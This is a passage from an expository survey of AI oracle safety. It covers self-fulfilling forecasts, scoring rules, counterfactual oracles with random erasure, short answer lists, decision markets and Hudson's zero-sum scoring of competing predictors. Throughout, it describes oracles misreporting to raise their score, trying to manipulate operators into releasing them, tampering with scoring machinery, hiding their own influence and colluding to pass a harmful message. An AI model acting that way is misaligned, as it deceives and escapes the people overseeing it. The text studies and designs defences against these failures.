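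Even under a perfect rule of this kind, the predictor would still prefer some self-consistent answers to others. Because G is strictly convex, the self-consistent answer with the best score is always either the lowest or the highest. The exponential rule always favours the highest. In the bank example with K = 100, the predictor announces about 0.915 and the true chance of a run is about 0.909, so the forecast is accurate but a bank run is likely. The mirror image of the rule favours low probabilities, and the predictor announces about 0.094.

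An engineer could therefore protect the bank by choosing the second rule, but somebody would have to make that choice again for every new question.

When there are three or more outcomes, as when a central bank may raise, hold or cut interest rates, no scoring rule makes the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. With two outcomes, forecasts lie on a line, and the designer can penalize misreporting heavily along it. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, which contains curves along which the honest score G is constant. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction in which moving the report along such a curve shifts the real probabilities in a direction that raises the predictor's score. Making G steeper doesn't remove this incentive, because G stays the same as the report moves along the curve.

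The proof establishes only a small unavoidable error, about 0.013 times the strength of the reaction when the reaction is weak. This is a lower limit, so the best achievable error may be larger. Splitting the question into three yes-or-no questions and adding up the scores doesn't avoid the theorem if the three answers have to sum to 1, because the total score is then a proper scoring rule for the original question.

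### How large the errors were in a simulation

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes to see how large the errors might typically be. In each run, they drew a random probability distribution for each outcome, which gave the real probabilities if the predictor announced that outcome as certain. If the predictor announced a mixture of outcomes, the real probabilities were the same mixture of the five distributions. They then searched for the announcement with the best expected quadratic score and compared it with the self-consistent one.

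They generated 1,000 reaction functions and abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948. The average distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.100, with a median of 0.076. For example, a predictor would be off by about 0.1 if it overstated one outcome's probability by 0.07 and understated another's by 0.07. The average distance from the best announcement to the self-consistent one was larger, 0.152, and in a quarter of the runs it was at least 0.21.

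The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the self-consistent answer's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31). This fits the formula for two outcomes, where the predictor's stake grows as its announcement moves away from 0.5.

These numbers are a poor guide to how wrong a real oracle would be. The reaction functions were not designed to resemble real depositors or voters, and they were strong. Oesterheld and colleagues' regression line implies an average strength of about 0.56, where 0 means no influence. The functions were also linear, whereas the bank's reaction function is curved and the central bank's has a jump. The 52 abandoned runs may have differed from the rest. Still, the simulation makes it unlikely that large errors occur only in carefully constructed examples.

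### Two predictors with the same training record

These results all concern a predictor that chooses its announcements to maximise its expected score. An excellent training record doesn't show that a predictor works this way. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, which its answers could not have influenced. One possible oracle reports the probability it calculates for each outcome. Another calculates the same probabilities, then gives whichever report would earn the best expected score. The two give identical answers on the historical data because the scoring rule is proper and the reports have no effect on the outcomes.

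An oracle that maximises its score and one that simply reports its estimates could give different answers once people act on those answers. Suppose a question has two self-consistent answers, an 80 per cent chance of outcome A and a 30 per cent chance, and both oracles give only self-consistent answers. The one that maximises its score picks 80 per cent, which earns 0.68 under the quadratic score, while 30 per cent earns 0.58. Simply reporting estimates doesn't favour either answer, so something else has to determine which one the other oracle gives.

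Rubi and Johannes think there is some reason to expect training to produce the honest oracle. Both oracles need to estimate the probabilities, but the honest one is simpler because the other also needs an extra calculation that never improves its score in training. This argument seems plausible for training on old data. It is weaker if training continues with outcomes that the oracle's own answers have influenced, because the extra calculation then starts to improve the score.

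Oracles could also differ in other ways and still earn the same training score, because historical data give them no opportunity to influence outcomes or the questions they are asked. An oracle might aim for the best expected score at the time it answers, or for the best score once the outcome is known. The second kind would have a reason to interfere after answering to make its prediction come true. Over all the questions it will ever answer, an oracle might instead maximise total accuracy, in which case it would gain from a rapid stream of easy questions, or minimise total error, in which case it would gain from being asked nothing.

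### Accuracy as a reason for belief

Philosophers have a parallel debate about people whose beliefs affect how accurate those beliefs are. Many of these philosophers treat accuracy as the main goal of belief and measure it with scoring rules. In an approach called epistemic decision theory, they assess beliefs by their expected accuracy, much as one might assess actions by their expected benefits. The debate is over whether a rational person may adopt a belief that goes against the evidence because doing so would make their beliefs more accurate overall.

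Hilary Greaves devised the best-known problem case. Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child isn't there, all ten will come out. Between these extremes, each child's chance of coming out falls steadily as her confidence rises that the first child is there.

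*Accuracy and the Imps*, a reply to Greaves, begins by measuring Emily's inaccuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of her beliefs. If she believes what she sees, her belief about the first child has no error, but her best belief about each of the other ten is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25, so the total is 2.5. If she convinces herself that the first child isn't there, that belief has a squared error of 1, but she can be correctly certain about the other ten, so the total is 1. She gets ten true beliefs by accepting one false one, just as the newspaper's predictor gets a more predictable bank by misreporting slightly.

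Few people think this would be rational. One way to resist the conclusion is to count more of Emily's beliefs. If she denies that the first child is there, she is also wrong about "all eleven children are outside" and many other combinations. Suppose we give equal weight to every proposition about which of the eleven are outside. The average squared error is then about 0.25 if she believes what she sees and 0.5 if she denies it, so denying it outright no longer makes her more accurate. But lowering her confidence in the first child to about 0.4 still reduces the average error slightly, from 0.2498 to 0.2485.

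Counting more propositions would not change the result in the bank example. The only propositions there are that there will be a run and that there won't, and the false announcement scores best even when both are counted. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this differs from Greaves's examples, in which a knowingly incorrect belief scores better only when several beliefs are counted together.

Others reply that a belief should fit the world and should get no credit for changing the world to fit it. They would judge Emily's beliefs with the children's chances held fixed. The only beliefs that pass this test are certainty about the first child and 0.5 for each of the others. The test resembles performative stability for predictors. It gives the right answer in the garden, but all three of the bank's self-consistent answers would pass it, and no answer would pass in the version with the central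 bank.

Michael Caie's example, which is closer to that version, uses the claim "Your confidence in this claim is below 0.5." If your confidence is 0.5 or more, the claim is false, and if it is lower, the claim is true. Caie asked what confidence would be most accurate if we score both the claim and its negation. The answer is 0.5 for the claim, which makes it false, and 1 for its negation. The total squared error is then 0.25, whereas the lowest possible error with two numbers that add up to 1 is 0.5. Maximizing accuracy therefore seems to require beliefs that violate the laws of probability. This could be a discovery about rationality, but it is more plausibly a sign that something is wrong with choosing beliefs for their effects.

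A newspaper that scored its predictor separately on "run" and "no run" would create the same incentive. If the central bank looks only at the probability given for "run", the predictor does best by reporting 0.5 for "run", which triggers the guarantee, and 0.9 for "no run".

Unlike Emily, a predictor can benefit from a false announcement without believing it. The children read Emily's mind, so she must hold the false belief to get its benefit. Depositors see only what the newspaper prints, so the predictor can announce that a run is certain while correctly believing that the chance of one will be 0.946, and its beliefs can be entirely rational even though its announcement is dishonest.

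## Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

The newspaper's predictor gains by announcing a false number because depositors read the number before the outcome decides its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose to score only answers that nobody has read. They call the result a counterfactual oracle, and it handles each question as follows:

1. The operators ask about something that an automatic system can check later, such as whether a certain bank will suffer a run this month.
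2. The oracle gives its answer, and the system seals it so that nobody can see it.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, perhaps one in a hundred.
4. If the draw erases the answer, no human ever sees it. The automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
5. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the operators read what it said.

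Let I be 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I × S(p, y),

where S is a proper scoring rule, p is the answer and y is the outcome. Let ε be the chance of erasure and b the baseline. With the quadratic score of 1 − 2(y − p)², the expected reward for answering p is

ε × [1 − 2(p − b)² − 2b(1 − b)].

The reaction function f does not appear, because depositors never see the answers that count. The oracle can't change ε or b, so its best answer is p = b. If the baseline is 0.5, announcing that a run is certain now has an expected score of zero, the worst available, although it was the best policy when every answer counted. An answer that persuades the operators to release the system also gains the oracle nothing, because they read it only after the oracle has received a score of zero.

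The design therefore replaces an ungrounded question with a grounded one. "How likely is a run if nobody reads this answer?" has exactly one correct answer, even in the version where the central bank's guarantee makes every published forecast wrong. The same reward works for quantities such as profits. With a suitable scoring rule, the oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability.

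### What erasure costs

If one answer in a hundred is erased on average, the oracle gets one scored example per hundred questions. A model that needs 10,000 examples would take about a million questions to train, and the operators would lose 10,000 answers. A newspaper that asked about each of 50 banks every week would collect about 26 examples a year. It would need nearly four years to estimate how often bank runs happen in unread cases with a standard error of 0.05, if the true frequency were about half.

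Erasing one answer in ten would produce examples ten times as fast, but people would go without those answers. Historical data are much easier to get, but unlike erased questions, they come from a time when nobody consulted the oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on their profit example, with 26 invented companies whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. They trained a small neural network on the erased cases only. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not on published forecasts. A company that would have made b makes 1.3b once the public reads a forecast of b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b. The squared error averages about 19 across the 26 companies.

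### Four designs on the same problem

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concludes that a simple sequence predictor can be counterfactual too, so the oracle doesn't have to be a system that seeks rewards. Armstrong also compared this kind of predictor with three other designs in a simulation.

In each round, the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5 and then observes a number y. Its loss is (x − y)². The average of y depends on x and equals x at two fixed points, −2 and 4. The outcome is much noisier at 4, so the average loss is 16 there and only 1 at −2. Announcing −2.5 gives a lower loss, 0.25, although −2.5 isn't a fixed point. Armstrong also included an answer with no loss, 2.5, to represent cheating by hacking the set-up or tricking a human.

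The designs work like this:

- The unaware oracle doesn't model its own influence, and announces the average of every y it has seen.
- The short-answer oracle tries the 11 whole numbers in the range, then keeps using the one with the lowest average loss.
- The long-answer oracle does the same with 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart.
- The counterfactual oracle announces the average of y over erased rounds only. One round in ten is erased, and the public then sees 0 instead of the oracle's number.

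| Design | Final answer | Average outcome when the public sees it | Average loss when the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unaware (30.7% of runs) | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| Short answers (50.3% of runs) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Short answers (49.7% of runs) | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| Long answers | 2.5 | cheating answer | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ignoring the influence turned out worst. The unaware oracle's loss was lower while it was still learning than after it had settled down. The long-answer oracle found the cheat because it tried everything, and the short-answer oracle missed it only because 2.5 isn't a whole number. The counterfactual oracle had no use for the cheat, since the public sees 0 in every round that counts. (Since Armstrong put the cheat there by hand, the simulation can't tell us how common such answers are.)

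The counterfactual oracle's answer of 1 is correct on average for erased rounds. But when the public sees that answer, the average outcome is 2, so it predicts the actual outcome less accurately than either of the short answers.

The oracle's answer also depends on what the public sees after an erasure. If Armstrong had used −3 as the replacement instead of 0, the average outcome in erased rounds would have been −4, so the oracle would have learned to announce that. A newspaper would similarly have to choose between a blank space, an apology and last month's figure. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes suggest using a much simpler oracle with fixed probabilities as the replacement. If that simple oracle always printed 0.3 for the bank, the counterfactual oracle would report f(0.3), which is 0.246.

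### A forecast about somebody else's world

Heitzig objects that such an answer assumes nobody learns it, which is false as soon as somebody reads it. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer may not hold in the reader's situation.

For the bank with a baseline of 0.5, the oracle prints 0.5 and the chance of a run becomes f(0.5) = 0.476, an error of 0.024. In the central-bank version, the baseline is 0.8, so the oracle prints 0.8. This triggers the guarantee and lowers the chance of a run to 0.1, an error of 0.7.

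Yet that forecast, which is off by 0.7, is probably the most useful in the example, since it prompted the central bank to prevent a run. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to be self-defeating. Judging this oracle by whether its published warnings came true would penalise it for the warnings that helped prevent harm.

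So Heitzig's objection seems right about a depositor, who wants to know whether the money is safe now that everyone has read the forecast. It has much less force for a central bank that is deciding whether to step in, because what it needs to know is what will happen if it does nothing. The newspaper could serve both by labelling the number clearly as the chance of a run had it printed no forecast. A depositor who knew f could then work out the real chance, but depositors generally don't know f. (The label might also change how they react, and so change f.)

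The baseline also remains a good answer when the forecast has little influence. It is least useful to someone like Heitzig's founder, whose investors are waiting for the forecast before they decide, because knowing what they would have done without it is of little use to her.

Erasing the oracle's answer removes only that answer's influence on the outcome. Suppose a hospital asks for a comatose patient's chance of survival. Even if the draw erases the answer, the doctors still form their own prognosis and may withdraw life support. A low estimate could therefore reflect their pessimism as much as the patient's condition. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a related warning about asking whether a treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer accurately only if the hospital tests the treatment when the answer is erased.

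### Keeping an unread answer out of the world

The expected reward above assumes that the oracle can't influence the draw. For an honest answer, the oracle earns between 0.5 and 1 on average if the draw erases the answer, and nothing otherwise. An oracle that could affect the draw would therefore try to cause more erasures. If the score were a penalty instead of a positive reward, it would try to prevent them.

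The oracle must not be able to foresee the draw either. If it could, it could answer honestly only when its answer was about to be erased and give any answer the rest of the time without penalty. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post by Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, describes a version of the same idea in which the training cases are chosen after the system has decided what to do.

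People must also not act on a guess about what the erased answer said. Suppose that after an erasure, the newspaper's editors print what their analysts think the oracle would have said. If the printed guess is g, the chance of a run is f(g), so the oracle does best by answering f(g). The guess is then correct only if g = f(g), so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all possible again, and the question is no longer grounded.

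The easiest way to guess an erased answer is to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to find this rule hard to keep, since they will want answers to all their questions and may ask the same thing in other words. Answers to related questions can also reveal much of an erased answer. If two banks have much the same customers, depositors may be able to infer most of an erased forecast for one from a published forecast for the other. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a single draw to cover many questions, with the scores added up, and grouping related questions under one draw would prevent this. Self-consistent answers could return in a similar way if several counterfactual oracles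 had different owners, because erasing one oracle's answer would leave the others' public.

Asking about a world where the oracle doesn't exist could avoid some of these problems. But Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would have a reason to build one and ask it the same question. A world where nobody can build any oracle would be so different from ours that predictions about it might be of little use. It would also be unclear how to train an oracle to make those predictions, because no random draw can produce such a world.

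*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead confines the erasures to the model of the world that the system uses for planning. The operators then lose no answers, but they also get no real unread cases to check the model against.

### What the reward can't guarantee

Even if the isolation is perfect, the argument shows only that the reward gives the oracle no incentive to influence its readers. Training on this reward might still produce a system that tries to influence them.

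Christiano's version offers some reassurance. If the learner can't predict which cases will count, it can't distinguish the cases it trains on from the cases people use, so a model that behaves well on the first should behave well on the second. But this guarantee covers only how often the model behaves badly. Suppose a model gives a manipulative answer to one question in 10,000, when the stakes are high enough. If the system erases and scores one answer in a hundred, there is a 99 per cent chance that people will read any given manipulative answer and the system will never score it. On average, the system would score only one such answer in every million questions.

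*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this gap between the reward and the trained model among the design's open problems. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objects that the score comes from a physical machine, which the oracle might be able to affect. One model might try to make its answer close to the recorded outcome, and another might try to make the machine register a small error. The two behave identically until they can tamper with the machine. Even the first model could improve its score by changing the recorded outcome, if it got the chance. The designers want a model that treats the outcome as beyond its influence even when it isn't, which one reply calls a rather unnatural kind of agent.

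Rubi and Johannes distinguish two ways a trained model could be counterfactual. It might believe that nobody will ever read its answers. This would be safer, but designers would have to remove the model's knowledge of its own situation, which is hard to do reliably and may make its predictions worse. Or the model might know that people read its answers and still answer a question about a world where they don't. Erasure seems more likely to produce the second kind. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows the question is about fiction, but may still choose an answer that impresses their friends.

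The argument also requires that the oracle optimize its score on each question separately. An oracle that optimized its total score could use the 99 answers that people read to make the outcome of the hundredth question easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many training methods produce oracles that optimize each score separately, but they don't know how to make this more likely.

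### Asking about every possible answer

The most recent work in this tradition concerns the Scientist AI, a predictor that the research organisation LawZero is building. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw on Armstrong and O'Rourke but would train the predictor on a different question. For different values of q, they would ask how likely an event would be if the predictor gave the answer q, whatever answer it would really give.

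Asking what would happen if a given answer q were announced gives the reaction function f instead of the baseline. For the bank, the correct reply is 0.476 when q is 0.5, and 0.9 when q is 0.9. Each question specifies the announcement, so it is grounded as long as nobody outside acts on the replies. Heitzig also directs the objection about false premises at this work, but the objection applies only to the simplest kind of counterfactual question, in which the answer is deleted or has no effect. It doesn't apply here because a depositor who reads 0.9 is in the world where the newspaper printed 0.9.

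The data is hard to find. The newspaper never sees what would have happened if it had printed other numbers, and erasures provide examples only for the baseline. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how much a predictor could learn about real depositors from toy situations.

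Even exact knowledge of f would not settle which self-consistent answer the predictor should print. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as picking the answer that commits the least about the future. For the bank, this could well be 0.6, which is the closest of the three answers to even odds but also the least stable. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead.

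Bengio and colleagues still use the unread answer, but as a baseline. In their design, a separate program withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a fixed threshold, compared with releasing nothing. Suppose that a bank run counts as harm and that its probability is 0.5 if the newspaper prints nothing, so the baseline log-odds are zero. Printing 0.9 raises them to about 2.2, printing 0.6 raises them to about 0.4, and printing 0.1 lowers them to about −2.2. A threshold of 1 would therefore block 0.9 but allow 0.6 or 0.1.

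## Short answer lists, conditional questions and competing predictors

A program that withholds harmful answers has to check each answer as it arrives. The operators could instead approve a few answers in advance, or accept only certain questions. They could also change the form of the question, or have several predictors compete to answer it.

### Short lists of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an oracle with a fixed list of permitted answers a low-bandwidth oracle. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either answer could lead the operators to release the system. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm and permitting only shorter answers.

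With k permitted answers, the oracle can steer among at most k results, so the damage can't exceed the worst of them, which may still be very bad. Suppose the newspaper's oracle can print only 0.1 or 0.9. It can't forecast that a run on the bank is certain, but its answer can still determine whether the bank will probably escape a run or probably suffer one. The limit is useful only if somebody has judged each permitted answer safe, given what people will do after reading it. Removing 0.9 would prevent the self-fulfilling forecast, but the newspaper could then never warn readers about a bank in real trouble.

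The limit also weakens quickly as people ask more questions. If each of n questions has k permitted answers, there are kⁿ possible sequences of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 sequences, and twenty allow more than a million. If the newspaper prints one of eleven permitted numbers every week, a year of forecasts has about 10⁵⁴ possible sequences, too many to check.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe operators who trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The operators could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half might be harmless on its own while some combinations are dangerous. The two oracles could also each supply half of a message that gets them both released.

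The remedy is to check and reward the first answer, shut down the first oracle, and only then ask the second. Each oracle's objective must also include only the reward for its own question. The first oracle then gains nothing from what the second adds. This doesn't work if the operators can check the first half of a message only after seeing the second, because neither oracle has been rewarded yet when they read the whole message. The remedy also removes only the motive for a harmful combination of answers, which could still arise by accident.

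### Screening the questions

An answer chosen from a short list can still make itself true. Suppose the oracle has to name the company whose shares will do best next week. Investors may buy the shares it names, so several answers could be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on anyone knowing it. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer with the highest expected reward is the same as if the oracle had stayed silent.

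Suppose the oracle must name one of two banks and gets a reward if that bank suffers a run. Without an answer, the chance of a run is 0.5 at the first bank and 0.2 at the second. Naming the first bank raises its chance of a run to 0.6. If naming the second raises its chance to 0.4, the first bank is still the best answer and the question passes the test. If naming the second raises its chance to 0.8, the oracle does better by naming the second bank, and the question fails. Passing means that the oracle gives the same answer as one that expects nobody to read it. That answer can still do harm, because naming the first bank makes a run there more likely.

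Questions about the past are safer in one respect, because no announcement can change whether a bank broke its lending rules last year. The oracle has no incentive to misreport, as long as the way its answer is checked doesn't depend on what the answer is. If auditors investigate only when the oracle answers yes, its answer affects what they find and therefore its score. Even a true answer about the past can still cause a run on the bank.

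Most useful questions are about the future, so a practical screen would have to allow announcements some influence on the event. The operators could accept a question only if the event's probability would change by less than, say, 0.05 across all the permitted announcements. A short list makes this easier to check because they need to know f at only a few points. They still have to estimate those values, and the newspaper can't try out several announcements on the same bank.

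The oracle probably has better information about f than anyone else, but its operators can't rely on it to report its own influence accurately. In the bank example, an honest oracle would report that its announcement can change the chance of a run by about 0.87, and the operators would reject the question. If it falsely reports 0.02, they accept the question, and it can then earn its best score by announcing that a run is certain. An oracle that maximises its total score therefore has an incentive to understate its influence. An oracle that treats each question separately has no such incentive, but it also has no incentive to estimate its influence accurately, because nobody can check the estimate.

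Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a different screen, using an oracle only where there is a single self-consistent answer and that answer is desirable. They propose this for oracles that reliably report self-consistent answers. It wouldn't be enough for an oracle that maximises its score, as the concert example showed. Somebody also has to know f to apply the screen.

### Asking about each option separately

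If an announcement affects the event only through somebody's decision, the operators can ask about each possible decision separately. In the version of the bank example where no published forecast is accurate, the central bank could privately ask for the chance of a run with its guarantee and the chance without it. The correct answers are 0.1 and 0.8, whatever the central bank then decides.

The options have to describe the decision in enough detail. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Conditional questions therefore work best for one decision-maker with a clear set of options. They are much less useful to a newspaper, because a thousand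 depositors who can each stay or withdraw have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of decisions.

Even with a single decision-maker and clear options, people can check only the forecast for the option they take. Suppose the central bank can make an emergency loan, after which the chance of a run is 0.4, or do nothing, after which it is 0.9. The bank picks the option with the lower forecast, and the oracle gets the quadratic score for that option.

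| Forecast with the loan | Forecast without it | Central bank's decision | True chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | lends | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | does nothing | 0.9 | 0.82 |

The oracle scores higher by forecasting that the loan would make things worse. Nobody discovers that this forecast is false, because the central bank never makes the loan. The forecast that people do check is perfectly accurate, so the error doesn't show up in the oracle's record. If the central bank had been choosing between the guarantee and doing nothing, with chances of 0.1 and 0.8, the oracle would have had no incentive to mislead it, since the better option was also the more predictable one.

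Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. As Hudson describes the result, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking option gets the one they would really prefer. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards accuracy regardless of which outcomes people want.

The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision-maker acts on the final forecasts, and forecasts for the options not chosen are not scored. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar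 is only 1/3. Each trader earns the difference between their forecast's score and the previous forecast's score.

If the last trader reports honestly, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because the forecast for wind was already right. If the trader reports 1/3 for solar and falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar. The trader then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company's chance of a profit is 33 per cent instead of 40.

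### Leaving some decisions to chance

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. They compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and rarely chosen questions count for correspondingly more.

In the loan example, suppose the central bank takes the better-looking option 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. The rare option's score then counts 100 times as much, which exactly makes up for its rarity. An honest oracle's expected score is 0.52 for the loan forecast and 0.82 for the other, a total of 1.34. Claiming 0.95 for the loan lowers the total to 0.735, so honest forecasts now score best. As with erased answers, a small random share of cases is enough to give the right incentive.

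However, the central bank must sometimes take the option it believes is worse. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can't reward honesty about every option unless every option has some chance of being chosen, and that using a single expert offers almost no way around this. The decision-maker can make that chance as small as it likes, but if an option has a one-in-a-million chance, the score has to count a million times as much when that option is chosen. Hudson adds that training an AI this way takes more and more data as the chance shrinks, and that people may not be able to commit to taking a terrible option when it is randomly selected. This seems a serious objection for a central bank or a hospital, but not for a website choosing between two layouts.

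*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to remove the lottery. Experts forecast observable stand-ins for the results of each option, so their scores don't depend on the decision and the decision-maker can simply take the best option. The idea comes from schemes that score people against their peers' reports when nobody can observe the truth. The method depends on finding a good stand-in for the effects of a loan that the central bank never makes.

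### Paying for good results

The decision-maker can also pay the oracle according to how good the outcome is. Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option and predicts its outcome in *Decision Scoring Rules*. They show that every rule that rewards honest advice amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the outcome.

For the bank, let y be 1 if there is no run and 0 if there is one. The oracle recommends an option and reports the chance m that the bank will avoid a run if the central bank takes it. One suitable payment is

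my − m²/2.

This is like buying m shares that each pay 1 if there is no run, at a price that starts at zero and rises with each purchase. If the true chance of no run is μ, the expected payment is mμ − m²/2, which reaches its maximum of μ²/2 at m = μ. That maximum is 0.18 with the loan, where μ = 0.6, and 0.005 with no action, where μ = 0.1. The oracle therefore does best by recommending the loan and honestly reporting 0.6.

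Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such rules can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how good its result will be on average. If the payment also depended on other details of the forecast, the expert would gain by recommending options with predictable details. For example, the best option might lead to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, while another option certainly leads to a bad outcome. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast would earn 0.1 on average for the best option and 1 for the bad one. The restriction doesn't matter in the bank example, because there are only two outcomes and so the average determines the whole forecast. It matters more when a central bank also wants to know how fast deposits would leave.

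Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar reward for questions that have no checkable answer, such as which of several research projects to fund. They would fund the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People could judge this however they liked, as long as they didn't know which project the oracle had picked.

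Rewarding the oracle for results gives it a stake in what happens. An oracle rewarded for the bank's survival would also have a reason to publish reassuring forecasts for depositors. Hudson objects that the decision-maker's goals are hard to specify, and that an outcome might change what people want or whether they can report it honestly. One possible reply is that people only have to judge the one outcome that occurs, which is easier than comparing forecasts over thousands of possible outcomes in advance. This is reasonable for routine decisions, where people can look back calmly at the result, but weaker for the cases that worry Hudson, because people misled by an outcome will misjudge it.

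All these methods assume that the oracle cares only about its payment. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who also care which decision people make. Chen and colleagues describe the solution as compensating the expert for decisions it likes less, which removes its reason to mislead anyone. To do this with an oracle, the operators would have to know what it prefers, which may be the hardest thing to find out about an advanced AI.

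### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson's own proposal keeps a symmetric scoring rule and uses at least two predictors. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. With two predictors, the first one gets

s(p₁, y) − s(p₂, y),

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule and p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the option taken. If the decision-maker takes a more predictable option, both scores rise and the difference between two honest forecasts stays at zero. Making the world less predictable doesn't help either, as Hudson explains in the comments on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, since it lowers both scores equally.

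The decision-maker also needs a rule for disagreements between the predictors, which in the main version is to believe the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose both predictors tell the central bank that the loan would lead to a 0.95 chance of a run. The central bank does nothing, and both predictors get zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 0.4, the central bank makes the loan, and the honest predictor expects to gain 2 × (0.95 − 0.4)² = 0.605 from the other. Predictors don't benefit from exaggerating the benefits of a bad option either, because the central bank then takes that option and the other predictor can gain by having forecast it correctly.

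Hudson proves that this works in general if every predictor knows the true probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. All the predictors report honestly about that option, and they have no reason to misreport the other options. Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this only if it is zero-sum, so the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

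Averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, but it can fail with three. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.4 with the loan and 0.45 without it, and all three predictors falsely say that the loan makes a run certain. Even if one of them switches to the opposite extreme, 0 with the loan and 1 without it, the averages are 0.667 and 0.633, so the central bank still does nothing. No predictor acting alone can profit from exposing the falsehood, although two acting together could.

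A decision-maker can use the method to find the best of a million options in about 20 comparisons, by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other. Hudson also shows how to get honest forecasts for other options by choosing at random among those that the decision-maker finds acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the decision-maker to risk taking a disastrous option.

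### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the idea using small neural networks as predictors in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecasts looked better. The training deliberately rewarded the predictors for influencing this choice.

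A predictor trained alone became more accurate across all the actions at first, then much less accurate, while its forecasts for the actions taken continued to score well. The decision-maker's results stopped improving. Predictors trained with the zero-sum reward kept becoming more accurate, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Hudson found no major changes with a different scoring rule, more than two predictors, averaged forecasts or earlier training on historical data.

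In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer decisions. Training each predictor against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as removing the reward for influencing the decision. Another method randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different forecasts from the same model, and this reduced the steering faster and further. Hudson suspects that disagreements between the forecasts led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions.

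These results show that training with this reward can stop a simple predictor from steering when the designers know exactly how its forecasts affect decisions. They are weak evidence about a predictor that can recognise when it is being trained. Hudson acknowledges that a model might learn to stop steering only in the training scenarios, but thinks this would be a somewhat unnatural lesson.

### Unequal knowledge, copies and collusion

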